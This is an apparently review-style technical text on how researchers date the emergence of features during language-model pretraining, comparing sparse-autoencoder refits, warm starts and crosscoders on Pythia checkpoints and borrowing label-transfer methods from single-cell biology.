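Even latents that dictionaries find reliably would often fail to qualify. In the GPT-2 dictionaries of Gerasimov and colleagues, which are smaller and let more latents fire per token, stable latents fire on 0.44 percent of tokens on average. The persistent lineages in Pythia are therefore selected from very common features, and their early appearance doesn't show when rarer ones form.

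Lowering the cut-off would not be enough, because a correlation based on only a few firings is unreliable. Suppose a latent for requests about weapons fires on one token in 10,000, so that the sample contains two such tokens. If its counterpart at the next checkpoint also fires on two, at equal strength, the correlation is 1 when both tokens coincide, about 0.5 when one does, and about 0 when neither does, so whether the lineage continues depends on a single token. Collecting 100 firings would take a million tokens of ordinary text, or far fewer from text chosen to contain such requests.

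This feature's rarity also makes it hard for the dictionaries to learn. It would occur about 26 times in 256,000 training tokens, so giving it a latent would do little to reduce the training loss. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests dictionaries on artificial data with known features, notes that very rare features are hard to learn, while very frequent ones dominate the reconstruction loss.

*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) adds a reason from the mathematics of training. The same error in a decoder direction produces a smaller correction if the feature is rarer. When the frequencies of $K$ features follow a power law with exponent $\alpha$, the widely used Adam optimiser still leaves a condition number of at least

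$$K^{\alpha/2},$$

which roughly measures how much more slowly the slowest directions converge than the fastest. For 16,384 features and $\alpha = 1$ it is 128. The work proposes a correction that divides out the frequency, and reports better learning of rare features with it. Nobody has yet applied it to a series of checkpoints.

For broad features, separate fits can already show between which two checkpoints a feature emerged, if several seeds agree. Rare features need larger budgets and texts rich in the relevant requests, both for fitting the dictionaries and for comparing them. The computing required is moderate. Inaba and colleagues needed at most an hour and a half on one graphics processor to fit a dictionary to 100 million tokens, so fitting five seeds at each of seven checkpoints would take about 53 hours for one layer of a model with 3.7 billion parameters. Such a study on Pythia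 could date the features that recognise a dangerous request, but not those that turn recognition into refusal.

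## Dictionaries built to share features across checkpoints

A warm start begins each fit from the previous checkpoint's dictionary, while a crosscoder covers all checkpoints at once. With either method, latent 512 at step 1,000 corresponds to latent 512 at step 143,000 by construction. Lineages can therefore be drawn without a separate matching step, but they can still be wrong.

### Warm starts

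Xu and colleagues call their warm-start procedure SAE-Track. In their main example, Pythia-410M, they trained the first dictionary from random weights on 300 million tokens, using the untrained model's activations. Each later dictionary started from the previous one's weights and trained on its own checkpoint's activations, using 5 million tokens for each of the next four checkpoints and 15 million for each of the rest. The series covers every public checkpoint up to step 22,000 and about every fifth one after that. The 57 dictionaries used about 1.1 billion tokens in total, whereas training each one from scratch on 300 million tokens would have taken 17 billion.

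The procedure relies on the paper's proof that one training step moves the activations only slightly, by at most $\eta L G$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $L$ bounds the activations' sensitivity to the weights and $G$ bounds the gradient's norm. A dictionary that fit the old activations should then need only small corrections to fit the new ones. But the proof doesn't limit how far the latents move, since a small change in the data can move a dictionary from one local minimum to another. The result is also weakest between steps 512 and 1,000, where the model changes fastest, because Pythia has no public checkpoints in that range.

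Xu and colleagues use this series to describe three phases of training, and find that most features form gradually. At first, latents respond to single tokens, such as "century", or to nothing recognisable. Latents for concepts then begin to form, such as one that fires on both "authentication" and "getRole()". The examples of this second phase come from steps 5,000 to 11,000. In the last phase, both token and concept latents stabilise.

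To measure this, they take the 25 tokens in context on which latent $i$ fires most strongly at the end of training, and follow the model's activations on those same tokens through every checkpoint:

$$M_i(t) = \overline{\mathrm{sim}}(\text{the 25 activations at } t) - \overline{\mathrm{sim}}(\text{random activations at } t).$$

Each term is an average cosine over pairs. This version of the measure needs only the final dictionary, so errors in the chain can't affect it, but it has other weaknesses. A latent for "century" scores high at step 0 because 25 occurrences of one word already have similar activations in a random network. In one GPT-2 run, even unrelated activations reached cosines near 1 early in training, and the measure dropped to almost zero for every feature at once. For refusal, the random activations would be a poor baseline because 25 dangerous requests resemble one another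 simply by being requests. Harmless requests with the same wording would be a fairer one.

### A kept number is not a kept feature

One latent in the series fires at step 0 on the word "firm" in any sense, including "issued a firm threat" and "landscape design firm". By the end of training, the latent has the same number but represents something narrower, and its strongest examples are all companies. Other latents switch to firing on an unrelated token or come to represent a concept.

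According to Xu and colleagues, strict tracking fails because distinct activations can merge during the middle phase, the saved checkpoints are too far apart for the continuity argument to hold, and a dictionary includes only some of the many features it could contain. They present SAE-Track as a tool for studying how features develop and do not claim that it preserves each feature's identity.

Warm starts may also hide change. If a feature disappears from the model, its latent may persist because 15 million tokens of refitting are too few to repurpose it. To see whether early latents crowd out later ones, Xu and colleagues started from the final dictionary and refitted backward through the checkpoints. The overall curves looked the same, so crowding is an unlikely explanation for the three phases. But the overall curves can match even if individual latents take on different meanings in the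 two directions. To test individual lineages, one could run the series backward and then forward again, and count the latents that return to their original firing patterns.

The method also needs its own same-checkpoint baseline. A researcher could continue fitting the dictionary on one unchanged checkpoint, 15 million tokens at a time, and count how many latents still change meaning. The same check would apply to a staged form of warm starting that researchers have used on a model with a planted backdoor.

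### One set of latents for all checkpoints

Crosscoders were first a tool for comparing layers of one model, or a base model with its chat version. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues applied them to a training run. Let $x_t$ be the activation vector that checkpoint $t$ produces for a given token. The crosscoder computes

$$z = \sigma\Big(\sum_t W_{\text{enc}}^{t}\,x_t + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_t = W_{\text{dec}}^{t}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}^{t}.$$

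The encoder adds up evidence from all checkpoints and produces one list of strengths $z$, with $\sigma$ setting weak values to zero. Each checkpoint has its own decoder, so latent $i$ has a separate decoder direction $d_i^t$ for every $t$. These directions can rotate during training, which takes care of drifting coordinates. They can also have any length. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \|x_t - \hat{x}_t\|^2 + \lambda \sum_t \sum_i \Omega\big(z_i\,\|d_i^t\|\big),$$

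where $\Omega(u) = u$ gives the L1 penalty.

The length of $d_i^t$ is what dates a feature. Suppose latent $i$ fires with strength 1 on certain tokens, and checkpoint $t$ represents the feature on those tokens with a vector of length $c$. If $d_i^t$ points in the right direction and has length $n$, the latent's part of the loss at that checkpoint is $(c-n)^2 + \lambda n$ each time it fires. This is smallest at

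$$n = \max\big(0,\; c - \lambda/2\big).$$

At checkpoints where the feature is absent, $c$ is 0. Any decoder vector length above zero would add both error and penalty, so the vector shrinks to zero. Plotting its length against training steps shows the feature's history, and the feature emerges where the curve first rises above zero.

The method's main weakness follows from the same formula. The crosscoder can record a feature as absent when the model already represents it faintly. With $\lambda = 0.4$, a feature of length 1 at the end of training gets a decoder direction of length 0.8, but at an earlier checkpoint where the feature had length 0.15, the decoder direction has length 0.

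A shared dictionary can also make a concept seem to emerge too early, because its encoder takes input from all checkpoints at once. On a request about explosives, the final model's activations may be enough to make a latent fire. The decoder for step 0 then reconstructs whatever the untrained network's activations have in common on such requests. These activations may overlap because the requests share vocabulary. Latents for the individual words should account for most of this overlap, but any remainder would look like an early trace of the concept.

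### What the crosscoder finds in Pythia

Ge and colleagues fitted crosscoders to the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using 32 checkpoints of each model, 20 of them from before step 10,000. The largest dictionaries have 98,304 latents for Pythia-160M and 32,768 for Pythia-6.9B.

Most latents follow one of two courses. Some are present in the random network, drop and recover around step 128, and then fade slowly. The others begin to form around step 1,000 and reach their greatest length at various later steps. Once formed, most of this second group stay above a length of 0.3 at more than 60 percent of the 32 checkpoints, which means at least 20. Only 21 checkpoints date from step 1,000 or later, so a latent that covers at least 20 and lasts to the end must have formed by step 2,000.

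Decoder directions change at about the same time. For most features, the directions before and after step 1,000 are nearly perpendicular, and afterwards they turn much more slowly. Ge and colleagues gave the decoders for all checkpoints identical starting weights, and any leftover influence of those weights would make the directions more alike. The near-perpendicular result is therefore stronger than the usual drift measurements, but the similarity they report between step 1,000 and the end of training is less secure.

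Ge and colleagues found that before step 1,000, when the model's loss was falling fastest, its predictions were approaching the frequencies of single tokens and token pairs. The loss came close to the lowest value that these frequencies allow. The researchers suggest that the model first learns these coarse statistics and only then develops many separate features.

More complex features tend to form later, but the correlation is weak. A language model rated 100 randomly chosen latents from 1 (a single word) to 5 (a rich theme), and the ratings correlated with the training step at which each latent's length peaked at $r = 0.31$, so complexity accounts for about a tenth of the variation in timing. Timing differs more clearly between particular types of feature. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, latents that respond to the preceding token formed between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction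 latents, which fire when a sequence begins to repeat and help predict how it continues, mostly formed between steps 10,000 and 100,000. A refusal feature would have to combine many contexts, so the later range is the better guide to when it would form, though neither range may apply.

The turn near step 1,000 also appeared in two other training runs of Pythia-160M, in a GPT-2 model, on a different collection of text, and with only 16 checkpoints. In the first two layers, though, most latents existed from the start. A latent's length can be a misleading measure because it can also change when other parts of the activations change. In the GPT-2 model, large vectors that encode token position dominated the activations early in training. Because Ge and colleagues scale the activations of every checkpoint to the same average length, the early features looked weak until the position vectors took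 up a smaller share.

### Does sharing cost accuracy?

Ge and colleagues report that their crosscoder, a single dictionary for 32 checkpoints, reproduced about as much variance at each checkpoint as a separate dictionary with the same settings, and used about as many active latents.

*Learning to Read Out* makes a similar comparison for Pythia-160M's readout, the matrix that produces its token scores. The shared dictionary, with 8,192 latents, reproduced 78 percent of the variance using about 204 latents per row of the matrix. Thirty-two separate dictionaries of the same size reproduced 73 to 82 percent using 925 to 1,150 latents per row. Both approaches have about 403 million weights in total, but the separate dictionaries trained for only a third as many passes.

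The shared dictionary could also describe checkpoints that lay between those it was fitted on. Averaging its encoder and decoder weights for the two neighbouring checkpoints lost about one percentage point of explained variance. All eight test checkpoints come after step 10,000, so features probably do not appear and disappear unnoticed between saved checkpoints in that period. The test did not cover the period around step 1,000.

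In a shared dictionary, a feature's history also depends on which checkpoints the researcher includes. In the main dictionary for Pythia-1B's readout, 24 percent of features peaked early and decayed, compared with 0.02 percent in a dictionary fitted only to checkpoints from step 256 onward. Some of that drop is unavoidable, since a dictionary can't fit features that faded before its first checkpoint. The shares of early, lasting and late features also changed with the dictionary's size and sparsity. The date of the readout's main reorganisation varied much less. It fell in the same early window in 20 of 21 Pythia dictionaries and in the adjacent window in the other. A crosscoder's date for a population of features is therefore more trustworthy than its date for a single latent.

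### From presence to effect

A long decoder direction shows that a feature is represented in the activations, but not that the model uses it. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) measured features' effects on model output directly in Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models with about a billion parameters each. They chose checkpoints where accuracy on grammar tests or the similarity of activations changed sharply, and fitted crosscoders with 16,384 latents to three checkpoints at a time. One Pythia triplet uses the checkpoints after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens (roughly steps 512, 2,000 and 143,000).

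Their test material consists of sentence beginnings with one right and one wrong continuation. After "The octopi", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". The score is

$$m = \log p(\text{wrong}) - \log p(\text{right}),$$

and a latent's indirect effect (IE) is how much $m$ rises when the latent's strength is set to zero. Bayazit and colleagues approximate this from gradients, since running every ablation would take too long. The relative indirect effect, RelIE, is each checkpoint's share of the total:

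$$\mathrm{RelIE}_i^{\,t} = \frac{|\mathrm{IE}_i^{\,t}|}{\sum_{s}|\mathrm{IE}_i^{\,s}|}.$$

A latent for plural nouns that denote people, such as "students", has shares of 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30 in the Pythia triplet, so it matters from the middle checkpoint onward. A latent for prepositions has shares of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99. The latents that matter most tend to respond to word fragments early in training and to grammatical classes later, and new ones keep gaining influence after accuracy has levelled off. In the multilingual model BLOOM, latents for one language gave way to latents shared by several.

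To check RelIE, Bayazit and colleagues ablated the ten most important latents for each task one at a time. They measured how well RelIE and a ratio of decoder lengths each predicted which of two checkpoints the ablation would affect more severely. For one type of sentence in Pythia, comparing the checkpoints at 128 million and 1 billion tokens, the rank correlation was 0.93 for RelIE and 0.32 for the length ratio. The gap was usually smaller, and in a few OLMo comparisons the length ratio did slightly better. RelIE has an advantage in this test because it approximates the same ablations. Still, the length ratio's low correlation in Pythia is a reason not to treat a birth date as the date when a feature began to matter.

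RelIE uses absolute values, so it counts a latent as shared even if the latent helps at one checkpoint and does harm at another. It also depends on the crosscoder having captured the feature correctly. If the penalty has shrunk a latent's decoder direction to zero at step 512, ablating that latent has no effect there, even if the model was using the feature.

Effects on the output also depend on the readout. *Learning to Read Out* reports that in Pythia-6.9B, a probe could tell singular from plural subjects almost perfectly by step 512, while the model's own choice between "is" and "are" was still at chance. The readout did not yet use the subject's number to choose the right verb. Measuring a feature's effect through the output can therefore underestimate it early in training. If a feature exists before the model has learned to refuse, the delay before it affects refusals could last for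 all of pretraining.

In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) measured how much of an activation the model needs, rather than following individual features. They studied seven models at eight checkpoints each. At each checkpoint, they split the activations into components with standard methods such as principal component analysis and gave each component a weight between 0 and 1. They looked for the smallest total weight that preserved either the activations or the model's predictions.

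Preserving the activations took 73 percent of the available weight, while preserving the predictions took 6.6 percent. The smaller portion lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, even though it reproduced almost none of the activations' variance. Much of what a crosscoder is trained to reconstruct may therefore have little influence on the model's output. But Bernas and colleagues fitted each checkpoint separately and did not match components across checkpoints, and they warn that their curves do not show when particular features emerge. Their method could show that a small part of the activations is enough for refusal at a given checkpoint, but not whether the same part was responsible at earlier ones.

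### Features that seem to belong to one model

The strongest evidence of false births comes from a comparison of just two models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues fitted crosscoders to the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025). Earlier work had treated a latent as new in the chat model if its decoder vector for the base model had a norm near zero. In the crosscoder trained with an L1 penalty, 3,176 latents met this condition, but many of them were also present in the base model.

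Minder and colleagues identify two causes. The first, Complete Shrinkage, is the effect in the formula above. The feature is weaker in the base model, and the penalty shrinks its decoder vector there to zero.

They call the second Latent Decoupling. Suppose both models represent a feature with length 1. One shared latent can describe it, with a penalty of $1 + 1 = 2$ each time it fires. Two latents that always fire together give the same reconstruction if one has length 1 in the base model and 0 in the chat model, and the other has the reverse. Their total penalty is also 2, so the loss doesn't favour the shared latent. If training produces the pair instead, a feature that both models share looks like one feature that disappeared and another that emerged. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with decoder directions that had a cosine similarity of 1.

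Their test, Latent Scaling, asks how much of the supposedly new latent the base model's activations contain. For latent $j$, it finds the factor

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_{\beta}\sum_x \big\|\beta\, z_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}} - x_{\text{base}}\big\|^2,$$

computes the same factor for the chat model, and divides the first by the second. A ratio near 0 means that the latent really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it equally. Applying the test separately to what the crosscoder reconstructs and to what it misses tells the two causes apart. A shrunken feature is left over in the error, while a decoupled one is in the reconstruction, under another latent's number.

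The correction is to replace the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which limits how many latents may fire. BatchTopK doesn't penalize the length of decoder vectors, so it doesn't push weak features to zero. A decoupled pair also uses two of the allowed active latents where a shared latent would use one. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, almost all the latents that seemed specific to the chat model passed both tests. Minder and colleagues could interpret many of them. Some respond to false information or to personal questions about the model, and several relate to refusal, each responding mainly to a different kind of trigger. So fine-tuning does seem to add some features, though a standard crosscoder exaggerates how many.

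### Do the same errors affect training histories?

Bayazit and colleagues used the L1 penalty, so both problems could affect their results directly. One of their latents, which responds to "man", has shares of 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46. It appears to matter early, stop mattering, and matter again at the end. A model could behave like this, but the shares would look the same if a second latent took over at the middle checkpoint.

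Ge and colleagues used a different penalty, with $\Omega$ based on tanh. It levels off for strong contributions, so it hardly shrinks them, but it has the same slope as L1 for weak ones. For Pythia-160M, they scaled activations to an average length of $\sqrt{768} \approx 27.7$ and set $\lambda$ to 0.3. By the formula above, this erases contributions shorter than about 0.15, which are tiny next to the whole vector. Complete Shrinkage therefore probably didn't delay many of their dates by much.

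They also trained a linear probe at each checkpoint to predict whether a latent fires, and compared its error with the length of the latent's decoder direction. The average correlation was −0.87, so the probe tended to predict features with longer directions more accurately. Since the probe can choose a new direction at every checkpoint, this is a better test for a training run than Latent Scaling, which reuses one direction and would fail when the directions turn at step 1,000. But *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) points out that dating concepts with a probe assumes its improvement reflects what the model has acquired.

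Latent Decoupling is the more serious worry. Ge and colleagues argue that training does not favor splitting a feature between latents, because that would waste a limited dictionary. Splitting does waste latents, but their penalty adds up a separate term for each checkpoint. If one latent covers a feature up to step 10,000 and another covers it afterwards, every checkpoint still has exactly one active contribution, and the total penalty is the same as for a single latent. Only the shortage of latents discourages the split, so splits should become more common as the dictionary grows.

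Ge and colleagues found three latents in their largest dictionary that fire on long passages of repeated text. Each appears abruptly, stays active for its own stretch of training, and vanishes abruptly. In dictionaries from 6,144 to 98,304 latents, almost exactly one latent for this concept was active at any checkpoint after step 2,000, but the number of different latents involved rose with dictionary size. Ge and colleagues describe such cases as rare and mostly confined to latents that fire often. They suspect that the firing pattern really changes a little each time. They may be right, but a list of when features appear and disappear would still show this feature appearing three times.

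The opposite error is to force two different features into one latent. Ge and colleagues argue that the features' firing patterns would conflict, because whenever one feature was present, the latent would add noise at the checkpoints that represent the other. They also saw no sign of mixed meanings in their latents. This is convincing for unrelated features, but less so for a feature whose meaning shifts gradually, because all checkpoints share one list of strengths. In a crosscoder, the latent for "firm" cannot fire on every sense of the word at step 0 and only on companies at the end, so the crosscoder has to use two latents or accept some error. A warm start would therefore show one latent that lasted, a crosscoder might show one latent disappearing and another appearing, and separate fits could show either, depending on the threshold.

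A BatchTopK crosscoder fitted to training checkpoints would discourage splits for the same reason as in the chat comparison. It would also be sensible to fit dictionaries of several sizes and search each for latents with similar directions at neighbouring checkpoints before accepting any estimate of when a refusal feature emerged.

### Birth dates on Pythia compared

Pythia is the one family of models on which researchers have tried all of these methods, although they dated different events.

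| Work | Method | Pythia models | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stecher and colleagues | Separate dictionaries | 160M, 410M | Long-lived lineage already present | By step 1,000 for 73% and 59% of them |
| Xu and colleagues | Warm start | 410M | Latents for concepts begin to form | Examples from steps 5,000 to 11,000 |
| Ge and colleagues | Crosscoder | 160M, 6.9B | Decoder directions begin to lengthen | Around step 1,000 for most |
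| Bayazit and colleagues | Checkpoint choice for crosscoders | 1B | Grammar accuracy rises from chance to above 90% | Between about steps 64 and 2,000 |
| *Learning to Read Out* | Crosscoder on the readout | 160M, 1B, 6.9B | Fastest reorganisation | Steps 512 to about 1,600 |

They agree that much changes around step 1,000. The rise in grammar accuracy is useful support because it doesn't depend on a dictionary. The early lineages from separate dictionaries are consistent with the crosscoder results, though their dates are too coarse to confirm them. The later examples from the warm start are also consistent if simple features emerge first and concepts take several thousand more steps.

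The methods give very different estimates of how long features survive in Pythia-160M. Stecher and colleagues found that only about 1 percent of the latents alive at step 1,000 belonged to persistent lineages, whereas Ge and colleagues found that most features, once formed, lasted through most of their checkpoints. Both results probably depend heavily on the method. Refitting breaks lineages, while a crosscoder is biased toward long-lived features. A feature that exists at only one of 32 checkpoints improves only one of 32 reconstruction terms, so it is seldom worth a latent, and short-lived features tend to be missing from the dictionary. The true rate of turnover presumably lies between the two results, but neither study is enough to determine where.

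They also differ on the features of the untrained network. In the crosscoder, these mostly fade, but many of the persistent latents that Stecher and colleagues found were already weakly active before training. The results may differ because the methods measure different things. A latent can keep firing on exactly the same tokens while its decoder vector shrinks to a third of its length, and its firing pattern would still correlate perfectly. Comparing firing patterns and decoder lengths for the same latents would show whether this explains the difference.

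The results also conflict on a third point, how closely early feature directions resemble the final ones. With separate dictionaries, the directions at step 1,000 looked almost random compared with the final ones, whereas the crosscoder's directions from just after the turn still resembled them. Refitting noise lowers the similarity between separate dictionaries, and identical starting weights may raise it in the crosscoder. Step 1,000 also falls right at the turn, so a small difference in timing could matter.

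A direct comparison would settle most of this. One could fit several separate dictionaries with different seeds to each of the crosscoder's 32 checkpoints, match each crosscoder latent to its counterparts by firing pattern, and compare the two birth dates for each latent. If a latent has a date from the crosscoder but no counterpart in any of the separate dictionaries, the crosscoder may have carried it back from later checkpoints. If most of the separate dictionaries contain the feature earlier than the crosscoder does, shrinkage or a split is the more likely cause.

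## Label transfer in single-cell biology, and its use for features

Comparing birth dates in this way requires a rule for deciding when a latent has no counterpart. Biologists face a similar problem when they have one collection of cells whose types they know and another, measured elsewhere or later, whose types they don't. Label transfer gives each cell in the second collection the type of its closest counterparts in the first. Many methods can also leave a cell unlabelled, and biologists have tested how well this works.

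### Cells, genes and batches

The cells of one body carry nearly the same genes but use different ones. A cell uses a gene by copying it into RNA, and single-cell RNA sequencing counts these copies for each gene in each cell. The result is a table with one row per cell and one column per gene. One table used in *A comparison of automatic cell identification methods for single-cell RNA sequencing data* (Abdelaal, Michielsen and colleagues, 2019) covers 8,569 human pancreas cells and 17,499 genes. Many entries in such tables are zero, either because the gene was inactive or because the measurement missed its RNA.

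Cells of the same type have similar rows, so researchers group the rows and use marker genes, which are typical of one cell type, to name each group. These names are uncertain because lists of marker genes can differ widely. Abdelaal and colleagues compared the markers that two public databases give for B cells, a type of immune cell. One database lists 33 genes and the other lists 110, but only 11 genes are in both.

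Cells that a laboratory processes together form a batch. Luecken, Büttner and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking atlas-level data integration in single-cell genomics*, list protocols, reagents, handling and sequencing depth among the technical causes of differences between batches. These differences can be large enough to be mistaken for biological ones. Label transfer between protocols can also work in only one direction. Abdelaal and colleagues found that classifiers trained on Seq-Well data did well on 10Xv3 data, but not the other way round.

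*Practical bioinformatics pipelines for single-cell RNA-seq data analysis* warns that batch effects are hardest to remove when they coincide with the process under study, such as development. If a laboratory measures all its five-day embryos in one batch and all its ten-day embryos in another, any difference between the two groups could come from age or from the batch. A study that fits one dictionary per checkpoint, each with its own seed, has the same problem, because a difference between dictionaries could come from the model's training or from the dictionary's seed.

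### How a label reaches a new cell

The simplest rule is to give each new cell the label of the most similar labelled cell. This rule mislabels any cell whose type is missing from the labelled data, because it always assigns one of the existing labels. Suppose the new data contain two kinds of pancreas cell, alpha and gamma, and the labelled data contain gamma cells but no alpha cells. The labelled cell most similar to a new alpha cell might then be a gamma cell, in which case the rule would label the alpha cell as gamma.

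Matching by mutual nearest neighbours, which biologists introduced for this kind of data in 2018, makes such errors less likely. Two cells from different datasets form a pair only if each is among the other's $k$ nearest neighbours. The labelled gamma cell's nearest neighbours in the new data are gamma cells, so the alpha cell does not form a pair with it. The Hungarian algorithm, in contrast, gives every item a partner as long as the other set has enough items.

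The original purpose was to correct batch effects. The difference between the two rows in a pair estimates the batch effect, and subtracting an average of these differences moves one dataset onto the other. *A benchmark of batch-effect correction methods for single-cell RNA sequencing data* notes that the method requires the datasets to share at least one cell type. The method also requires batch effects to be smaller than the biological differences and perpendicular to them, which may not always be true.

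In *Comprehensive integration of single-cell data*, Stuart, Butler and colleagues (2019) built a label-transfer method on these pairs, which they call anchors. They released it in version 3 of the software package Seurat. The method first places both datasets in a shared space with fewer dimensions, for example by canonical correlation analysis, which finds patterns of gene activity common to both. Pairs of cells that are among each other's five nearest neighbours in this space become anchors.

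Two checks then reduce the influence of bad anchors. First, the software uses the original measurements of up to 200 informative genes to find the new cell's 200 nearest labelled neighbours, and discards the anchor if its labelled cell is not among them. It then scores each remaining anchor from 0 to 1, giving higher scores when the two cells' neighbourhoods, made up of the 30 nearest cells in each dataset, overlap more.

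Finally, the anchors vote. For a new cell $c$, the software takes the 50 nearest anchors and computes

$$D_{c,i} = \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{dist}(c, a_i)}{\mathrm{dist}(c, a_{50})}\right) S_i,$$

where $a_i$ is the $i$-th nearest anchor and $S_i$ is its score. Close anchors with high scores therefore count most. After a smoothing step, the software scales the weights to sum to 1 and adds them up by label. If three anchors have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the labels alpha, alpha and beta, the cell scores 0.8 for alpha and 0.2 for beta.

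A cell of an unknown type should get a low top score, but this happens only if the anchors around it have conflicting labels. The scores sum to 1 however far away the anchors are, so if all 50 anchors are beta cells, the cell scores 1 for beta.

Stuart and colleagues tested the method 166 times on pancreas and retina data. In each test, they removed one cell type from the labelled data and checked whether cells of that type received the lowest scores. Seurat was more accurate than two rival methods, and its wrong labels tended to have low scores. However, the researchers adjusted the new data so that the missing type made up exactly 20 percent of it, then left the lowest-scoring 20 percent of cells unlabelled. The test therefore shows that the scores rank cells well, but not where to set the threshold when nobody knows how many cells are new. With checkpoints, the number of new features is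 usually unknown.

A different approach is to model how the counts arise. Xu, Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic harmonization and annotation of single‐cell transcriptomics data with deep generative models*, introduced scANVI, which gives each cell $n$ a short hidden vector $z_n$ for its biological state. The distribution of $z_n$ depends on the cell's type $c_n$. A neural network predicts the cell's counts $x_n$ from $z_n$, a number for sequencing depth, and an identifier $s_n$ for the dataset the cell comes from. Because the network receives $s_n$ separately, $z_n$ doesn't have to encode the batch. Once fitted, the model estimates the probability of each type for an unlabelled cell,

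$$p(c_n \mid x_n, s_n).$$

Unlabelled cells also help to fit the model, which is useful when labels are scarce. But these probabilities, like Seurat's votes, sum to 1 over the known types. Using the identifier $s_n$ for checkpoints in a training history would also be risky, because the network could remove real learning from $z_n$ as if it were a batch effect.

### Leaving a cell unlabelled

Abdelaal and colleagues compared 22 classifiers on 27 datasets. They measured accuracy on each cell type with the F1 score, which combines the share of that type's cells a classifier finds with the share of its labels for that type that are right. They then took the median over types. Most classifiers did well when the types were distinct. A support vector machine, a general-purpose method that separates types with flat boundaries, did best overall.

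Several classifiers can decline to label a cell, which makes F1 scores misleading on their own. On one large mouse dataset, the support vector machine with this option had a median F1 of 0.994 with all the data and 0.993 with 1 percent of it, but it left 1.3 percent of cells unlabelled in the first case and 28.9 percent in the second. A study of lineages could look just as accurate while leaving out most of its latents, so it should report both its accuracy and the share of latents it leaves out.

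Abdelaal and colleagues tested rejection directly by training classifiers on one tissue and applying them to another, where the classifiers should leave every cell unlabelled. The methods scmapcluster and scPred rejected nearly every cell in all four tests. The support vector machine failed when trained on mouse pancreas and tested on mouse brain. It classified every brain cell it did not reject as a beta cell.

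They then removed some types of immune cell from the training data and tested the classifiers on those types. When they removed all T cells, the support vector machine labelled almost all of them as B cells, even though T cells differ clearly from the other cells in the dataset and should have been easy to reject. When they removed only the CD4+ T cells, it rejected 75.57 percent of them, because it could not confidently assign them to either of two groups of similar CD8+ T cells still in the training data. After the researchers removed one of these groups as well, the rejection rate fell to 10.53 percent.

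The classifier measured how far the best label scored above the others, not how well that label fitted. The same error could easily occur with refusal. Suppose a dictionary at step 1,000 has no latent for dangerous requests but has one for questions in general. If every other latent is a far worse match, a rule based on the best match's lead would accept the question latent as an early refusal latent. The threshold should therefore apply to the similarity itself.

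*Label Projection*, an online benchmark from Open Problems, compares 14 methods on six datasets and includes three control methods. Lineage studies should also include controls, by running their matching rule on pairs of dictionaries where it should find no matches.

### Correcting too much

Luecken and colleagues tested 16 methods for merging datasets on 13 tasks, with more than 1.2 million cells in total. They used 14 measures of how well each method removed batch effects or preserved biological differences. On the more complex tasks, methods that did well at one of these goals often did worse at the other.

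Their lung data show how this happens. The samples came from the airways and from the tissue where gas exchange takes place, and the cells that line blood vessels have different functions in each. Two methods, Seurat and BBKNN, merged these cells across the two locations, while a third, Scanorama, kept them apart. Merging is useful for a broad overview of cell types, but it removes a real difference between the cells from each location.

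Cell types that occur in only one batch are also at risk. In a task with human immune cells, several types, including red blood cells and their precursors, came from a single study. The method Harmony kept the cells of each type together but made these types overlap. Any feature that emerges late in training faces the same risk, since it occurs only at later checkpoints.

Rescaling every gene to the same spread before merging the data removed batch effects better in 79 percent of comparisons, but preserved biological differences less well in 72 percent.

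The methods scGen and scANVI, which take cell-type labels as input, could preserve cell states found in only one batch when the labels distinguished those states. When the labels did not record a difference, scGen in particular tended to remove it along with the batch effect. Labels for refusal would therefore have to distinguish recognising a dangerous request from declining it, or a similar method might merge the two.

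Luecken and colleagues point out that time points can count as batches. A method that treated checkpoints as batches would move the early latents towards the final ones, making features appear to emerge earlier and remain more stable than they do.

### From cells to latents

Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) have already applied single-cell tools to sparse autoencoders, in *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images*. They fitted dictionaries to an image model trained on over 100,000 images of neurons derived from Parkinson's patients and healthy people. They then treated the latents like single-cell data, using a table with a row for each image and a column for each latent. They justify this partly because most entries are zero in both kinds of data. When they aligned the images with real RNA data, they could transfer labels with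 over 70 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent by chance.

Tracing a feature requires the table to be turned on its side, with latents as rows and texts as columns:

| Single-cell biology | Dictionaries |
|---|---|
| Cell | Latent |
| Gene | One text from a fixed set |
| Activity of a gene in a cell | How strongly a latent fires on a text |
| Cell type | Feature, such as recognising requests about weapons |
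| Time point | Checkpoint |
| Batch | Seed of the dictionary |

The first row is the weakest part of this correspondence. A cell exists before anyone measures it, and changing the protocol alters its counts but not the cell, whereas a latent is partly a product of the fit, so changing the seed can remove or replace it. Batch correction can't fix this because it subtracts a shift that similar cells share, and there is no obvious reason why a new seed would shift the firing patterns of similar latents in the same direction.

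Latents can also reduce one another's activations, whereas one cell's RNA doesn't reduce the RNA in another cell. When a latent absorbs part of a general feature, the general latent fires less, so a row can change because another row changed.

Seurat's scores and votes rely on large groups of similar cells, and a cell type usually has many cells in a dataset. A feature may have only one latent in a dictionary, so the 30 nearest neighbours of a refusal latent in its own dictionary would mostly represent other things. Fitting several dictionaries to one checkpoint can supply a group of similar latents, because ten dictionaries may contain ten versions of the same latent.

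The columns also differ, because researchers have to choose the texts, while the organism determines the genes. The set of texts may not need to be huge. When Stuart and colleagues used label transfer to predict the amounts of 25 proteins on bone marrow cells, accuracy improved little beyond 250 to 500 genes. But they had ranked the genes by contribution to the variation between cells, so researchers would need to select the texts in a similar way.

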